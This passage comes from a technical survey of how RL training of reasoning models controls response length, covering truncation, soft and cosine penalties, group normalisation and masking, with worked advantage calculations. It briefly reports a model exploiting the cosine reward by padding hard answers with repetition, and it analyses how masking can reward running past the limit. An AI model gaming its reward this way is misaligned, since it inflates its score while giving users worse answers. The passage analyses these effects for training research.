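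Accuracy still hadn't returned to its original level, and Liu and colleagues found that the model's entropy was collapsing. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and when it collapses, the sampled responses become too alike to learn from. They traced the collapse to PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherits. Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by more than a set fraction within an update, usually 20%. This hardly affects a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 stops being reinforced at 0.012. Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but they included many words that begin a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After Liu and colleagues raised the upper threshold to 28%, entropy dropped at first and then recovered.

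The tight limit also left many prompts on which every response got the same score. At the start of training, all 16 responses scored zero on nearly half of the prompts, mainly because all 16 were too long. Later, all 16 were right on nearly 40% of prompts. Liu and colleagues discard both kinds of prompt and draw new ones until the batch is full, a technique from *DAPO* called dynamic sampling. Without it, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, whereas with it, length fell quickly and then grew back toward the limit.

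They attribute the early plateau to overfitting to easy prompts. But when every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero, so the rewards can't make responses longer or shorter. Dynamic sampling probably helps by putting more groups with mixed rewards into each update, including groups for hard problems where a few responses have just begun to fit within the length limit.

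### DLER's results and a re-test

With all three changes, average response length over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens (69%) for the 7B model and from 10,499 to 2,466 tokens (77%) for the 1.5B model. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy rose on every benchmark for both models. Their tests allowed 32K tokens, so the trained models had learned to stop early on their own.

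Wrong answers also became shorter, although stopping early on a problem the model cannot solve earns no reward. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's correct responses fell from 245 reasoning steps to 108, and its wrong ones fell from 736 to 131. The tendency to stop earlier must have spread from problems where it was rewarded.

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-tested both DLER models with 32 responses per problem and got a worse result for the larger one. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 before and after DLER training.

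| Model | Tested by Liu and colleagues | Tested by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.8% → 34.4% | 30.0% → 35.8% |
| 7B | 55.4% → 55.6% | 55.1% → 50.6% |

Wu and colleagues found that the 7B model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 39.9% to 33.6% after DLER training, while its scores on two easier benchmarks rose slightly. DLER competes with their own method, and with only 30 problems the drop could be due to chance. But both teams got nearly the same score for the original 7B model, so a generally harsher test probably doesn't explain the drop. DLER's claim of full recovery is well supported for the 1.5B model but doubtful for the 7B model on the hardest problems.

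In Liu and colleagues' data, training also narrowed the range of problems that the 7B model could solve with an equal number of samples. With one response per AIME 2024 problem, the original and trained models were almost equally accurate. With 16 responses per problem, the original solved 83.3% of the problems at least once and the trained model 75.2%. The trained model needed 256 responses per problem to reach 83.3%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that generating these 256 in parallel took 85 seconds, while the original took 221 seconds for its 16. This saves time for anyone who can recognise a correct answer among the 256.

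A difficulty-aware variant, DA-DLER, sets the limit for each prompt. If at least half of the model's sampled answers are correct, the limit is 2,000 tokens; otherwise it stays at 4,000. After another 150 training steps, average length fell from 2,466 to 2,106 tokens for the 1.5B model, with almost no change in accuracy on most benchmarks. For the 7B model, average length fell from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

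Liu and colleagues also applied most of their recipe to a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Average response length fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the loss to public training problems that are too easy for such a strong model. To recover the lost accuracy, they kept only the largest quarter of the weight changes, multiplied these by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. AIME accuracy rose to 66.7% and average length to 3,237 tokens, 46% below the original.

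### Tight limits on hard problems

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) gives the most systematic comparison of hard limits, which it uses as baselines for another method. All runs train Qwen3-8B, a stronger reasoning model than the R1 distillations, with ordinary GRPO. Responses in testing could be up to 40,000 tokens long on the three mathematics sets and 32,768 elsewhere. The last two columns are averages over seven benchmarks, which also cover science, coding, common sense and long documents.

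| Training limit | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5% | 75.5% | 93.6% | 69.9% | 8,298 |
| 16K | 67.0% | 76.2% | 94.0% | 69.8% | 7,633 |
| 8K | 61.9% | 72.9% | 93.8% | 68.6% | 6,337 |
| 8K, then 4K | 55.5% | 71.2% | 93.4% | 66.9% | 5,434 |

Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, hardly changes, while accuracy on AIME 2025 falls by 13 points. Before training, the model used an average of 4,837 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 17,402 on AIME 2025. Most of its usual work on MATH-500 therefore fits within an 8K limit, but much of its usual work on AIME 2025 does not. The average over seven benchmarks shows little of the AIME 2025 loss.

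These runs lasted only 50 steps, and longer training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. In Skywork-OR1's first stage, accuracy among finished responses was still falling at step 50, and in Liu and colleagues' batch-wise run, recovery began after about 100 steps. Qwen3-8B also hadn't adapted to its 8K limit, and still averaged 12,758 tokens on AIME 2025 after training. However, accuracy in Wang and colleagues' 4K run fell over 500 steps.

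### Cutting only unusually long responses

Wu and colleagues' own method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), is meant to shorten answers to easy problems without putting more pressure on hard ones. They noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning lengthens responses even to prompts that the model already answers correctly every time. Responses to these prompts have zero advantage, so their rewards can't be the cause. Words such as "wait" and "however" also became more frequent in answers to both easy and hard problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to reconsider its work on hard problems and then does the same on easy ones.

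DOT acts only when all sampled responses to a prompt are correct. It sets a cutoff at their mean length plus three standard deviations. If the mean is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 300, the cutoff is 1,900. DOT cuts any response that exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens back to the cutoff, and the verifier checks what remains. If the answer came after the cut, the reward changes from 1 to 0.

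GRPO penalizes this single zero heavily. Wu and colleagues sample 32 responses per prompt. When one fails after the cut and the other 31 succeed, the failed response gets an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others gets +0.18. DOT's rule depends on large groups. In a group of eight, no response can be more than 2.65 standard deviations above the mean length, so DOT would never cut anything.

The normal generation limit still applies to all prompts. With a limit of 8K, the method changed AIME 2024 results as follows.

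| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0% → 52.2% | 15,498 → 5,151 |
| 7B | 55.1% → 62.6% | 13,088 → 4,903 |
| 32B | 72.4% → 73.2% | 10,299 → 4,151 |

DOT truncated fewer than 0.5% of the responses. Without it, the same 1.5B run reached 51.5% accuracy with 6,879 tokens, so the 8K limit and the other parts of the recipe accounted for 83% of the reduction in length and nearly all of the gain in accuracy. DOT shortened responses by a further 25% with no visible loss of accuracy.

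Lowering the general limit to 4K reduced accuracy on AIME 2024. The 32B model fell to 65.3%, 7 points below where it started, and the 7B model scored 54.8% instead of 62.6%. DOT allows long responses on hard problems, but that can't help when the general limit has already cut them off.

### Optimiser or penalty?

Liu and colleagues claim that a better optimiser improves results under the same penalty, and that with a good optimiser the shape of the penalty no longer matters much. To test the first claim, they trained the 7B model using DLER's optimiser and the reward from Laser, an earlier method with a more elaborate length reward. The resulting model was more accurate than the published Laser models, and its responses were of similar length or shorter.

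Zhao and colleagues combined the truncation reward with a simpler optimiser, which removes the KL penalty and GRPO's normalisation. This reduces training to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own responses that are correct and fit within the length limit. Truncated responses contribute nothing to the update, so long answers become rarer only because short, correct ones become more likely. On five benchmarks, the 7B R1 distillation's responses shrank from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, while accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. In the same comparison, *ThinkPrune*, which also relies on truncation, reduced responses to 4,188 tokens and accuracy to 69.7%. The two methods use different schedules as well as different optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

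The details of DLER's optimiser seem less important than having some protection against the same problems. Wu and colleagues and He and colleagues both kept GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Both teams also filtered out prompts whose responses all received the same reward, guarded against entropy collapse, and trained at 8K without losing accuracy on AIME 2024.

For the second part of the claim, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and Laser, using the same optimiser for all four. The penalties gave different balances of accuracy and length, and none was best on both. Training with truncation took the least compute, because generation stops at the limit. *SLAT* shows a similar trade-off in a different training setup. Truncation averaged 46.2% accuracy with 923 tokens, while two penalties based on the lengths of other responses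 in the group gave 45.7% with 617 tokens and 43.9% with 515. Someone who wants to limit compute might well prefer the 617-token result.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* reports that an adaptive penalty on tokens written after the first correct answer works better than hard length limits, but its full method begins with an extra round of supervised fine-tuning. Without that round, the adaptive penalty reached an average accuracy of 68.8% with an average length of 6,303 tokens, almost the same as the 8K limit's 68.6% and 6,337 tokens. This comparison gives little reason to prefer the adaptive penalty for accuracy or length.

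A length penalty can still ruin a training run if it depends on how a response's length compares with the group's average. *PACE* (2026) tested such a penalty, and training accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps while responses kept getting shorter. The penalty always favours the shorter responses in a group, however short the whole group has become. Scoring truncated answers as failures avoids this problem because the reward doesn't depend on length below the limit.

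Wu and colleagues' ablations come closest to a direct test, because they change the penalty and the optimiser separately within one recipe. All these results are for the 1.5B model with an 8K limit. They use KL-Cov to counter entropy collapse, and predictive sampling is their version of dynamic sampling.

| Variant | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AMC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 52.2% | 5,151 | 80.6% | 3,140 |
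| DOT applied to every group | 47.8% | 5,071 | 79.7% | 3,014 |
| Without KL-Cov | 47.9% | 6,057 | 79.3% | 3,856 |
| Without predictive sampling | 48.9% | 5,637 | 79.1% | 3,576 |

Cutting outliers on every prompt, including those that the model sometimes gets wrong, lowered the AIME 2024 score by 4.4 points and saved almost no tokens. Removing either part of the optimiser lowered it by 3.3 to 4.3 points. On AMC, an easier competition, all three changes lowered the score by 0.9 to 1.5 points, too close together to rank the changes. The ablations support Liu and colleagues on the importance of the optimiser, but they also show that the choice of which responses to cut matters even with a good optimiser.

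## Penalties that grow as a response nears the limit

A soft length penalty lowers the reward gradually as a response nears the limit, rather than suddenly at it, so the policy learns that long responses receive less reward even when all of them finish before being cut off.

### A linear deduction below the limit

For a response of n tokens, *DAPO* adds the following term to the reward for correctness:

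R_length = −min(1, max(0, (n − (L − B)) / B)),

where L is the generation limit and B is the length of the interval in which the penalty grows. The correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The published run used L = 20,480 and B = 4,096, so length costs nothing up to 16,384 tokens.

At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval, the deduction is 0.5, so a right answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. A response that is cut off at the limit gets −2, while a right answer that ends just below the limit gets about 0. Even the longest right answer therefore scores higher than the shortest wrong one, which gets −1.

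Every 1,000 tokens inside the interval lowers the reward by 0.24, while tokens before it carry no penalty. A right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so spending another 1,000 tokens on checking inside the interval increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 12 percentage points.

The penalty also separates truncated responses from wrong answers. In the earlier example of eight responses, three were right, two were wrong and three were truncated. If the five finished responses all end before the interval, the advantages change as follows.

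| Response | Truncation scored as plain failure | With the soft penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.29 | +1.23 |
| Finished, wrong | −0.77 | −0.28 |
| Truncated | −0.77 | −1.04 |

The soft penalty increases the policy's incentive to finish a response but reduces its incentive to avoid finishing with a wrong answer. In *DAPO*'s cumulative ablation, adding this penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%.

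*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested a version that deducts only from correct answers, with L at 14,000 tokens and B at 2,000. It compared this penalty with interrupting the model's reasoning and making it answer. At a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours, replacing interruptions with the penalty did not improve performance.

### How normalisation magnifies a small deduction

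GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny deduction into a large advantage. Suppose that all 16 responses to a prompt are right, and that 15 of them end before the penalty interval while one runs to 17,000 tokens. The deduction for the long response is 616/4,096, or 0.15. Write d for this deduction. The group's mean reward is 1 − d/16, which puts the long response 15d/16 below the mean, and the standard deviation is √15 · d/16. The advantage of the long response is therefore

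A = −(15d/16) / (√15 · d/16) = −√15 = −3.87.

The size of the deduction cancels out, so a response one token into the interval would get −3.87, as would one that used nearly all of it. A wrong answer among 15 right ones gets the same value, so training discourages a slightly long right answer as strongly as a wrong one.

A single wrong answer in the group changes this, because the gap of 2 between the rewards for right and wrong answers then accounts for most of the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages when one right answer is 17,000 tokens long and all other responses end before the interval.

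| Right answers out of 16 | Long right answer | Each other right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| 12 | +0.42 | +0.59 |
| 15 | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| 16 | −3.87 | +0.26 |

With 12 right answers, the long one keeps a positive advantage until about 18,570 tokens, compared with about 16,930 when there are 15. The penalty takes effect at shorter lengths on prompts the model usually answers correctly, where long responses are probably least useful. This reasoning does not justify the jump between 15 and 16 right answers.

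*DAPO* avoids the jump through dynamic sampling. An all-right group with one long response has unequal rewards, but the rule counts right answers and ignores the total reward, so it drops this group anyway. It also drops all-wrong groups, in which a single long response would get −3.87 and the 15 shorter wrong answers would each get +0.26. The price is that the policy learns nothing about length from prompts that it always or never solves. (A truncated response counts as not right, so a group with 15 right answers and one truncated response stays in the batch.)

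This protection depends on how the software applies the filter. verl's *Recipe* (2025) documents an implementation of the method in verl, an open-source training library. Its example configuration filters on accuracy, as the original method does, but the setting also accepts total reward. Filtering on total reward brings back the groups whose responses are all correct but differ in length, along with the advantage of −3.87. Reducing the penalty's multiplier from 1 to 0.1 would not help in those groups, because the multiplier also cancels out.

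Other recipes describe their filter by its effect. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* refers to filtering prompts with zero variance. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) filtered out prompts with zero gradient signal. Taken literally, both descriptions fit a test on the total reward, which would keep groups whose responses are all correct but differ in length.

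Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Liu and colleagues do, also solves the problem. If that standard deviation is about 1, the long response in the group where every answer is correct gets an advantage of only −0.14.

The same cancellation affects penalties that cover the whole range of lengths. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts α · n/L from the reward, where α sets the strength of the penalty, and recommends a small α to limit the influence of length. With group normalisation, a small α limits this influence only in groups with both right and wrong answers. When all answers are right, α cancels and the advantage depends entirely on length.

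### Gazal-R1

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used the soft penalty to train a 32-billion-parameter medical model on multiple-choice questions. In an early run, the average response shrank from about 1,428 tokens to 245 and then recovered to 465. They tried ratios of 4:1 and 2:1 between the maximum length and the penalty threshold. Both led to nearly the same response length, but the 4:1 setting took more steps to reach it.

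Average length fluctuated after step 500 and dropped sharply after step 600. Adly and colleagues considered 465 tokens reasonable for explaining a multiple-choice answer, but some responses were badly written and seemed to contain hallucinations. They concluded that the penalty was too blunt and had begun to suppress necessary reasoning.

Group normalisation may have contributed. Their changes to GRPO included a higher clipping threshold and a loss averaged over tokens, but they do not mention dynamic sampling. Before reinforcement learning, the model already answered 86.9% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical benchmark. Training therefore probably included many groups in which every answer was right, and in those groups normalisation turns any deduction into large advantages. This would also fit the similar outcomes at the two ratios. Group normalisation doesn't explain the whole drop,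 however. If the penalty-free range extended well beyond 245 tokens, the penalty was zero for most responses by then, and the policy must have kept shortening its responses further than the reward required.

The evidence against the soft penalty is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They replaced it with a cosine reward and a repetition penalty, and the new run also became unstable, at around step 526. The model put nearly every word in bold and added meaningless filler before it recovered. The final model scored 87.1% on MedQA and improved by 2.0 to 2.3 points on two other medical benchmarks, but lost 0.4 points on a fourth. The soft-penalty run has no matching scores, so these results don't show which reward led to better answers.

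### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the cosine reward in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They first trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with a plain reward for correct answers and a context window of 16K tokens. Both models already wrote long solutions because the researchers had fine-tuned them on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, responses grew until many exceeded the window, and training accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero.

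In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the plain reward shortened responses because the limit was far below the model's usual length. In the runs by Yeo and colleagues, responses had room to grow, and the plain reward did not stop the growth before responses began to exceed the limit. The share of responses over the limit did level off below 100%, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that truncation had begun to push the model toward shorter responses.

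Their reward follows half a cosine wave:

R(n) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πn/L)),

where r_0 is the reward at zero length and r_L is the value that the curve approaches at the limit. *AAPO* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. Right and wrong answers have separate values of r_0 and r_L. For right answers the reward falls with length, to encourage efficiency. For wrong answers it rises, to encourage the model to think longer about problems that it cannot yet solve. A response that reaches the limit gets a separate exceed-length penalty instead.

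To see the effect, take a limit of 16,384 tokens and let the reward fall from 1 to 0.5 for right answers and rise from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones, with an exceed-length penalty of −1. (These values are only for illustration.)

| Tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| 8,192 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 12,288 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 16,384 | −1 | −1 |

If extra length doesn't change the model's accuracy, these values favour longer responses on prompts the model gets right less than half the time and shorter responses on the rest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a much steadier response length and training accuracy with the cosine reward than with the plain reward, and it also did better on the test benchmarks.

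The reward settings strongly affect response length. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for right answers rise with length, responses grew explosively. Responses were also longer when the reward for right answers was lower relative to that for wrong ones. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, since the model must be more confident before it stops and answers when a right answer gains less compared with what a wrong one loses.

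With enough training, the model also exploited the reward. It lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, and it used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches. In the example above, padding a wrong answer from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens raises its reward by 0.35. The exceed-length penalty doesn't prevent this, because the model can stop padding before it reaches the limit. The pressure to lengthen responses was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the formula.

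Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. It worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens instead of deducting it from the reward for the whole response. They also gave each kind of reward its own discount factor, which sets how far back credit or blame extends from the point of reward. A low factor suited the repetition penalty because it kept the blame close to the repeated tokens, but the correctness reward and the exceed-length penalty needed a high one. When the factor for correctness was too low, the model abandoned approaches too quickly.

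The repetition penalty made responses shorter and improved the test scores. With both the cosine reward and the repetition penalty, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. With the plain reward, training from the same starting point collapsed. The gain is modest, so the main benefit was probably stable training.

### Rewarding length directly

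A reward that rises with length for right and wrong answers alike gives the model even more reason to run into the limit. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced a linear reward from earlier work,

R = n/L + (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0).

Response length surged, and by step 54 the limit truncated 52.9% of responses. Accuracy dropped severely.

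This outcome is unsurprising given the formula. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a right answer of 1,000 tokens earns 1.33 and a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.98. If the length term also applies to truncated responses, each of them earns 1, more than any wrong answer that finishes. On a problem it cannot solve, the model would then earn the most by writing until it reaches the limit.

Xin and colleagues propose a length reward that rises until the response reaches a chosen fraction p of the limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. They combine it with a reward for correct formatting and do not check whether answers are right during training. With p = 0.5, the preferred length is 1,536 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained this way averaged 56.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for training on correctness alone. More than half of that difference comes from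 solving two more problems on AIME 2024, so the result suggests that the two methods perform about equally well.

Moving the peak between p = 0.4 and p = 0.8 made little difference, with averages ranging from 55.4% to 57.4%. At p = 1, where nothing discourages long responses, length quickly approached the limit and truncation followed. At p = 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise. Even with a peak below the limit, Xin and colleagues saw some responses repeat phrases, apparently because the added length earned reward.

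### Comparing responses with one another

All the rewards so far measure a response against a fixed limit. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a reasoning model, uses the other responses to the same prompt as its yardstick. Its length term is based on

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. A right answer gets λ. A wrong answer gets λ only when it is negative, and otherwise 0, so brevity never earns a wrong answer a bonus. The trainer multiplies the term by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. If all responses have the same length, the term is zero.

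If the responses in a group range from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, a right answer gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 4,000 and −0.5 at 6,000. A wrong answer gets 0 at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and −0.5 at 6,000. If the responses range from 2,000 to 2,040 tokens, a right answer still gets +0.5 at the shortest length and −0.5 at the longest, although the two lengths differ by only 40 tokens.

| Reward | Yardstick for length | Longer right answers | Longer wrong answers |
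|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Fixed limit | Lose reward near the limit | Lose reward near the limit |
| Cosine, from Yeo and colleagues | Fixed limit | Lose reward | Gain reward until the limit |
| Linear, tested by Xin and colleagues | Fixed limit | Gain reward | Gain reward |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Shortest and longest in the group | Lose reward | Lose reward beyond the midpoint |

The penalty in *DAPO* stops favoring shorter responses once all responses end before a fixed interval, because it is then zero. A penalty based on length relative to the group, like the one *PACE* tested, has no such stopping point. But it adapts to the prompt, so a hard problem whose solutions all take 15,000 tokens incurs no extra penalty.

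*Kimi k1.5* limits the effect of small differences in another way, by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose again that 16 answers are right, 15 of them with 5,000 tokens and one with 5,010. The longer answer's reward falls below the group mean by 0.94 times the penalty's weight, so a weight of 0.1 limits the difference to 0.09. In preliminary experiments the length penalty could slow early training, so the team trained without it at first and then applied it at constant strength.

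Length penalties that keep GRPO's division can slow training down. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also describes them as prone to early collapse, with accuracy dropping abruptly as responses shorten. To avoid this, GRPO-λ applies the length penalty only to the prompts with the highest share of right answers, where shorter responses are least likely to hurt accuracy.

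### Accuracy at different lengths

Nohara and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the strength of length control. They trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, using a limit of 16K tokens and most of the settings from *DAPO*. They replaced DAPO's soft penalty with other methods, so their results concern length control in general more than that penalty's formula.

They applied ALP to all three models. It subtracts β · n · max(accuracy, 1/G) from the reward, where accuracy is the share of the G responses to the prompt that are correct, so the deduction per token is larger on easier prompts. On the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, they also tested RLOO-LP, which compares a correct answer's length with the average for correct answers to the same prompt, and DRPO, which gives shorter correct answers more weight but never a negative training signal. Varying the strength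 of each method produced policies with a wide range of average lengths.

With all three methods, the distilled model was most accurate at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks. The largest reported gain from length control was for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best of several ALP runs reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while training without a length penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. Choosing the best run somewhat favours ALP in this comparison.

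On AIME 2025, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as its responses got longer. Qwen3-1.7B's score on that test also rose with length, from 27.4% to 35.6%. On the other three benchmarks, its unpenalised version matched or slightly exceeded the best ALP run. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is so hard that even their longest responses were shorter than ideal. This is not fully convincing for the 4-billion-parameter model, because its unpenalised version scored about as well on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. Each test has only 30 problems, so the difference in results may partly reflect the particular problems.

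Truncation during testing doesn't explain why the longest responses were less accurate. For the distilled model, they remained less accurate when the evaluation limit was doubled from 32K to 64K tokens, and most responses that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one. Lack of training doesn't explain why the policies with the shortest responses did badly either. When Nohara and colleagues compared all runs after 576 GPU-hours, strong penalties still reduced accuracy, even though shorter responses had allowed more training steps in that time. Liu and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost through shortening to poor optimisation, but Nohara and colleagues' runs already used dynamic sampling and avoided the instability of reusing old samples. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from the shortening itself.

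Longer responses can also improve the accuracy of majority voting without improving the accuracy of single responses. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. In most settings, it was right on more problems as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of individual responses levelled off or fell. Individual accuracy lagged because longer responses differed from the most common answer more often. A length penalty can therefore help someone who uses a single response but hurt someone who takes a majority vote over many.

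## What masking truncated responses trains the policy to do

Masking leaves a truncated response out of the policy loss, so the update doesn't directly make its tokens more or less likely. Failure scores, fixed penalties and soft penalties instead give the response a reward.

A verifier marks sound but unfinished reasoning as wrong, and masking is meant to keep the model from being penalised for it. According to *DAPO*, such penalties can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. The problem is worst under a tight length limit, where a large share of the responses in a batch may be marked wrong even though the verifier has not checked their reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) masks truncated responses in its 24K training stage on the grounds that a reward of zero could penalise long reasoning on difficult problems too heavily.

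He and colleagues hoped, more specifically, that masking would make the optimiser improve accuracy among finished responses (a in their formula J = p · a) instead of raising the completion probability (p) by shortening responses.

### Mask-before and mask-after

He and colleagues define two versions of masking, which differ in whether truncated responses count in the group's baseline. In mask-before, the trainer removes truncated responses before computing the baseline:

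Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(R_finished)) / std(R_finished) if response i finished, and 0 if it was truncated.

In mask-after, the trainer computes the baseline from the whole group and removes truncated responses afterwards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(R_all)) / std(R_all) if response i finished, and 0 if it was truncated.

R_finished is the set of rewards for the finished responses to the prompt, and R_all also includes the zero rewards of the truncated ones. The equations in *DAPO* normalise rewards over the whole group, so adding a loss mask for truncated responses to them gives mask-after.

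In the earlier example of eight responses, three were right, two were wrong and three were truncated. Mask-after keeps the mean of 0.375 and the standard deviation of 0.484. Mask-before uses only the five finished responses, which have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.490.

| Responses | Scored as failures | Mask-after | Mask-before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right | +1.29 each | +1.29 each | +0.82 each |
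| 2 wrong | −0.77 each | −0.77 each | −1.22 each |
| 3 truncated | −0.77 each | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the five finished | +2.32 | +2.32 | 0 |

The sum in the last row shows whether the update favours finishing, because all five responses it covers ended within the limit. Under mask-after, their advantages add up to +2.32, so the update on balance favours finishing. Under mask-before, the advantages are measured from the finished responses' own mean, so they sum to zero for any mixture of right and wrong answers. The update then favours some finished responses over others, but it does not favour finishing itself.

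If all five finished responses had been right, mask-before would have produced no training signal, because their rewards would have been equal. Mask-after would have given each of them an advantage of +0.77, which could reinforce only the fact that they finished, unlike the rest of the group.

### What a zero advantage amounts to

Masking truncated responses has the same effect on the update as giving each one a reward equal to the baseline, because its advantage would then be zero. This works like a fixed penalty, except that its size changes with the policy.

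This makes it possible to reuse the earlier formula for fixed penalties, ∇J = (m − c) · ∇p + p · ∇m, where m is the average reward of finished responses and c is the constant for unfinished ones. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, m is the accuracy a. Mask-before sets c to a, and mask-after sets it to the overall mean, p · a. (The results below leave out the division by the standard deviation and assume a large group.)

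| Treatment | Effective reward for truncation | Push to finish | Push to answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failure | 0 | a · ∇p | p · ∇a |
| Mask-after | p · a | a · (1 − p) · ∇p | p · ∇a |
| Mask-before | a | 0 | p · ∇a |

The push to answer better is the same in all three rows, so masking changes only the push to finish. Mask-before removes it. Mask-after keeps a share of 1 − p, the truncation ratio, of the push that failure scoring would give. This share rises as truncation gets worse, from 5% at a truncation ratio of 5% to 90% at a ratio of 90%.

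Masking also makes running out of tokens preferable to giving a doubtful answer. In the example, a truncated response has an effective reward of 0.6 under mask-before, so training favours finishing only when the response has more than a 60% chance of being right. Under mask-after, the threshold is 37.5%. When truncation counts as failure, there is no threshold, because a truncated response scores zero and a wrong answer scores no less. If the policy learns to run past the limit in the two cases where it would have answered wrongly, accuracy among finished responses rises from 60% to 100%, but the policy still solves the problem three times out of eight.

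Mask-before would be fair if truncated responses, given more tokens, were correct as often as finished ones. This may sometimes be true, but truncated responses include loops and failed attempts at hard problems, and nearly doubling the length cap in the *GVS5H* coding runs added few correct answers.

### Reward conditional on finishing

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) derives the effect of masking for PPO, which takes its baseline from a critic instead of a group. Of the paper's two variants, the one that filters truncated responses from both the actor (the policy) and the critic corresponds to mask-before, because the critic then learns the average reward of finished responses only. The one that filters them from the actor alone corresponds to mask-after.

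Consider one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of response y and r(y) for its reward. The average reward among finished responses is

m = (1/p) · Σ π(y) · r(y), with p = Σ π(y),

where both sums run over finished responses. By the quotient rule,

∇m = (1/p) · Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) − (m/p) · ∇p.

Since ∇p is the sum of ∇π(y) over the same responses, the two terms combine:

∇m = (1/p) · Σ (r(y) − m) · ∇π(y).

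Finally, ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇ log π(y), and dividing π(y) by p gives the probability of y among finished responses. Hence

∇m = average over finished responses of (r(y) − m) · ∇ log π(y).

The right-hand side is the update that a trainer computes after removing truncated responses from both the policy loss and the baseline. This trainer maximises m, the reward *conditional on finishing*. The objective does not include the chance of finishing, so that chance can fall without lowering the objective.

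If the critic also learns from truncated responses, its prediction is the overall average reward J instead of m. The update becomes

∇m + (m − J) · ∇ log p.

The extra term pushes the policy toward finishing whenever finished responses have a higher average reward than the whole set. In the example, m − J is 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225. Truncated responses still don't enter the policy loss, but their zero rewards lower the baseline, which raises the advantage of every finished response.

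The derivation treats a whole response as a single action and assumes an accurate critic and no clipping. A real PPO critic makes a prediction at every token, and Zhou and colleagues note that the identity need not hold exactly there, but the effect on the critic is similar. Suppose that only 10% of the continuations from some point in a response would finish, and that 90% of those would be right. A critic trained on all responses learns to predict a reward of 0.09 at that point, while one trained only on finished responses learns to predict 0.9 and gives the policy no signal that most of these continuations will hit the limit.

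### A choice between two methods

A hypothetical policy illustrates how far the objectives can diverge. It solves a problem by one of two methods. The short method always finishes within the length limit and is right 60% of the time. The long method finishes 10% of the time, but is right in 90% of those cases. The policy starts by choosing each method half the time, so 55% of its responses finish, 62.7% of the finished ones are right, and 34.5% of all responses are right.

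Training can change only how often the policy chooses each method. Following the three gradients in the table above, again without dividing by the standard deviation, leads to these end points.

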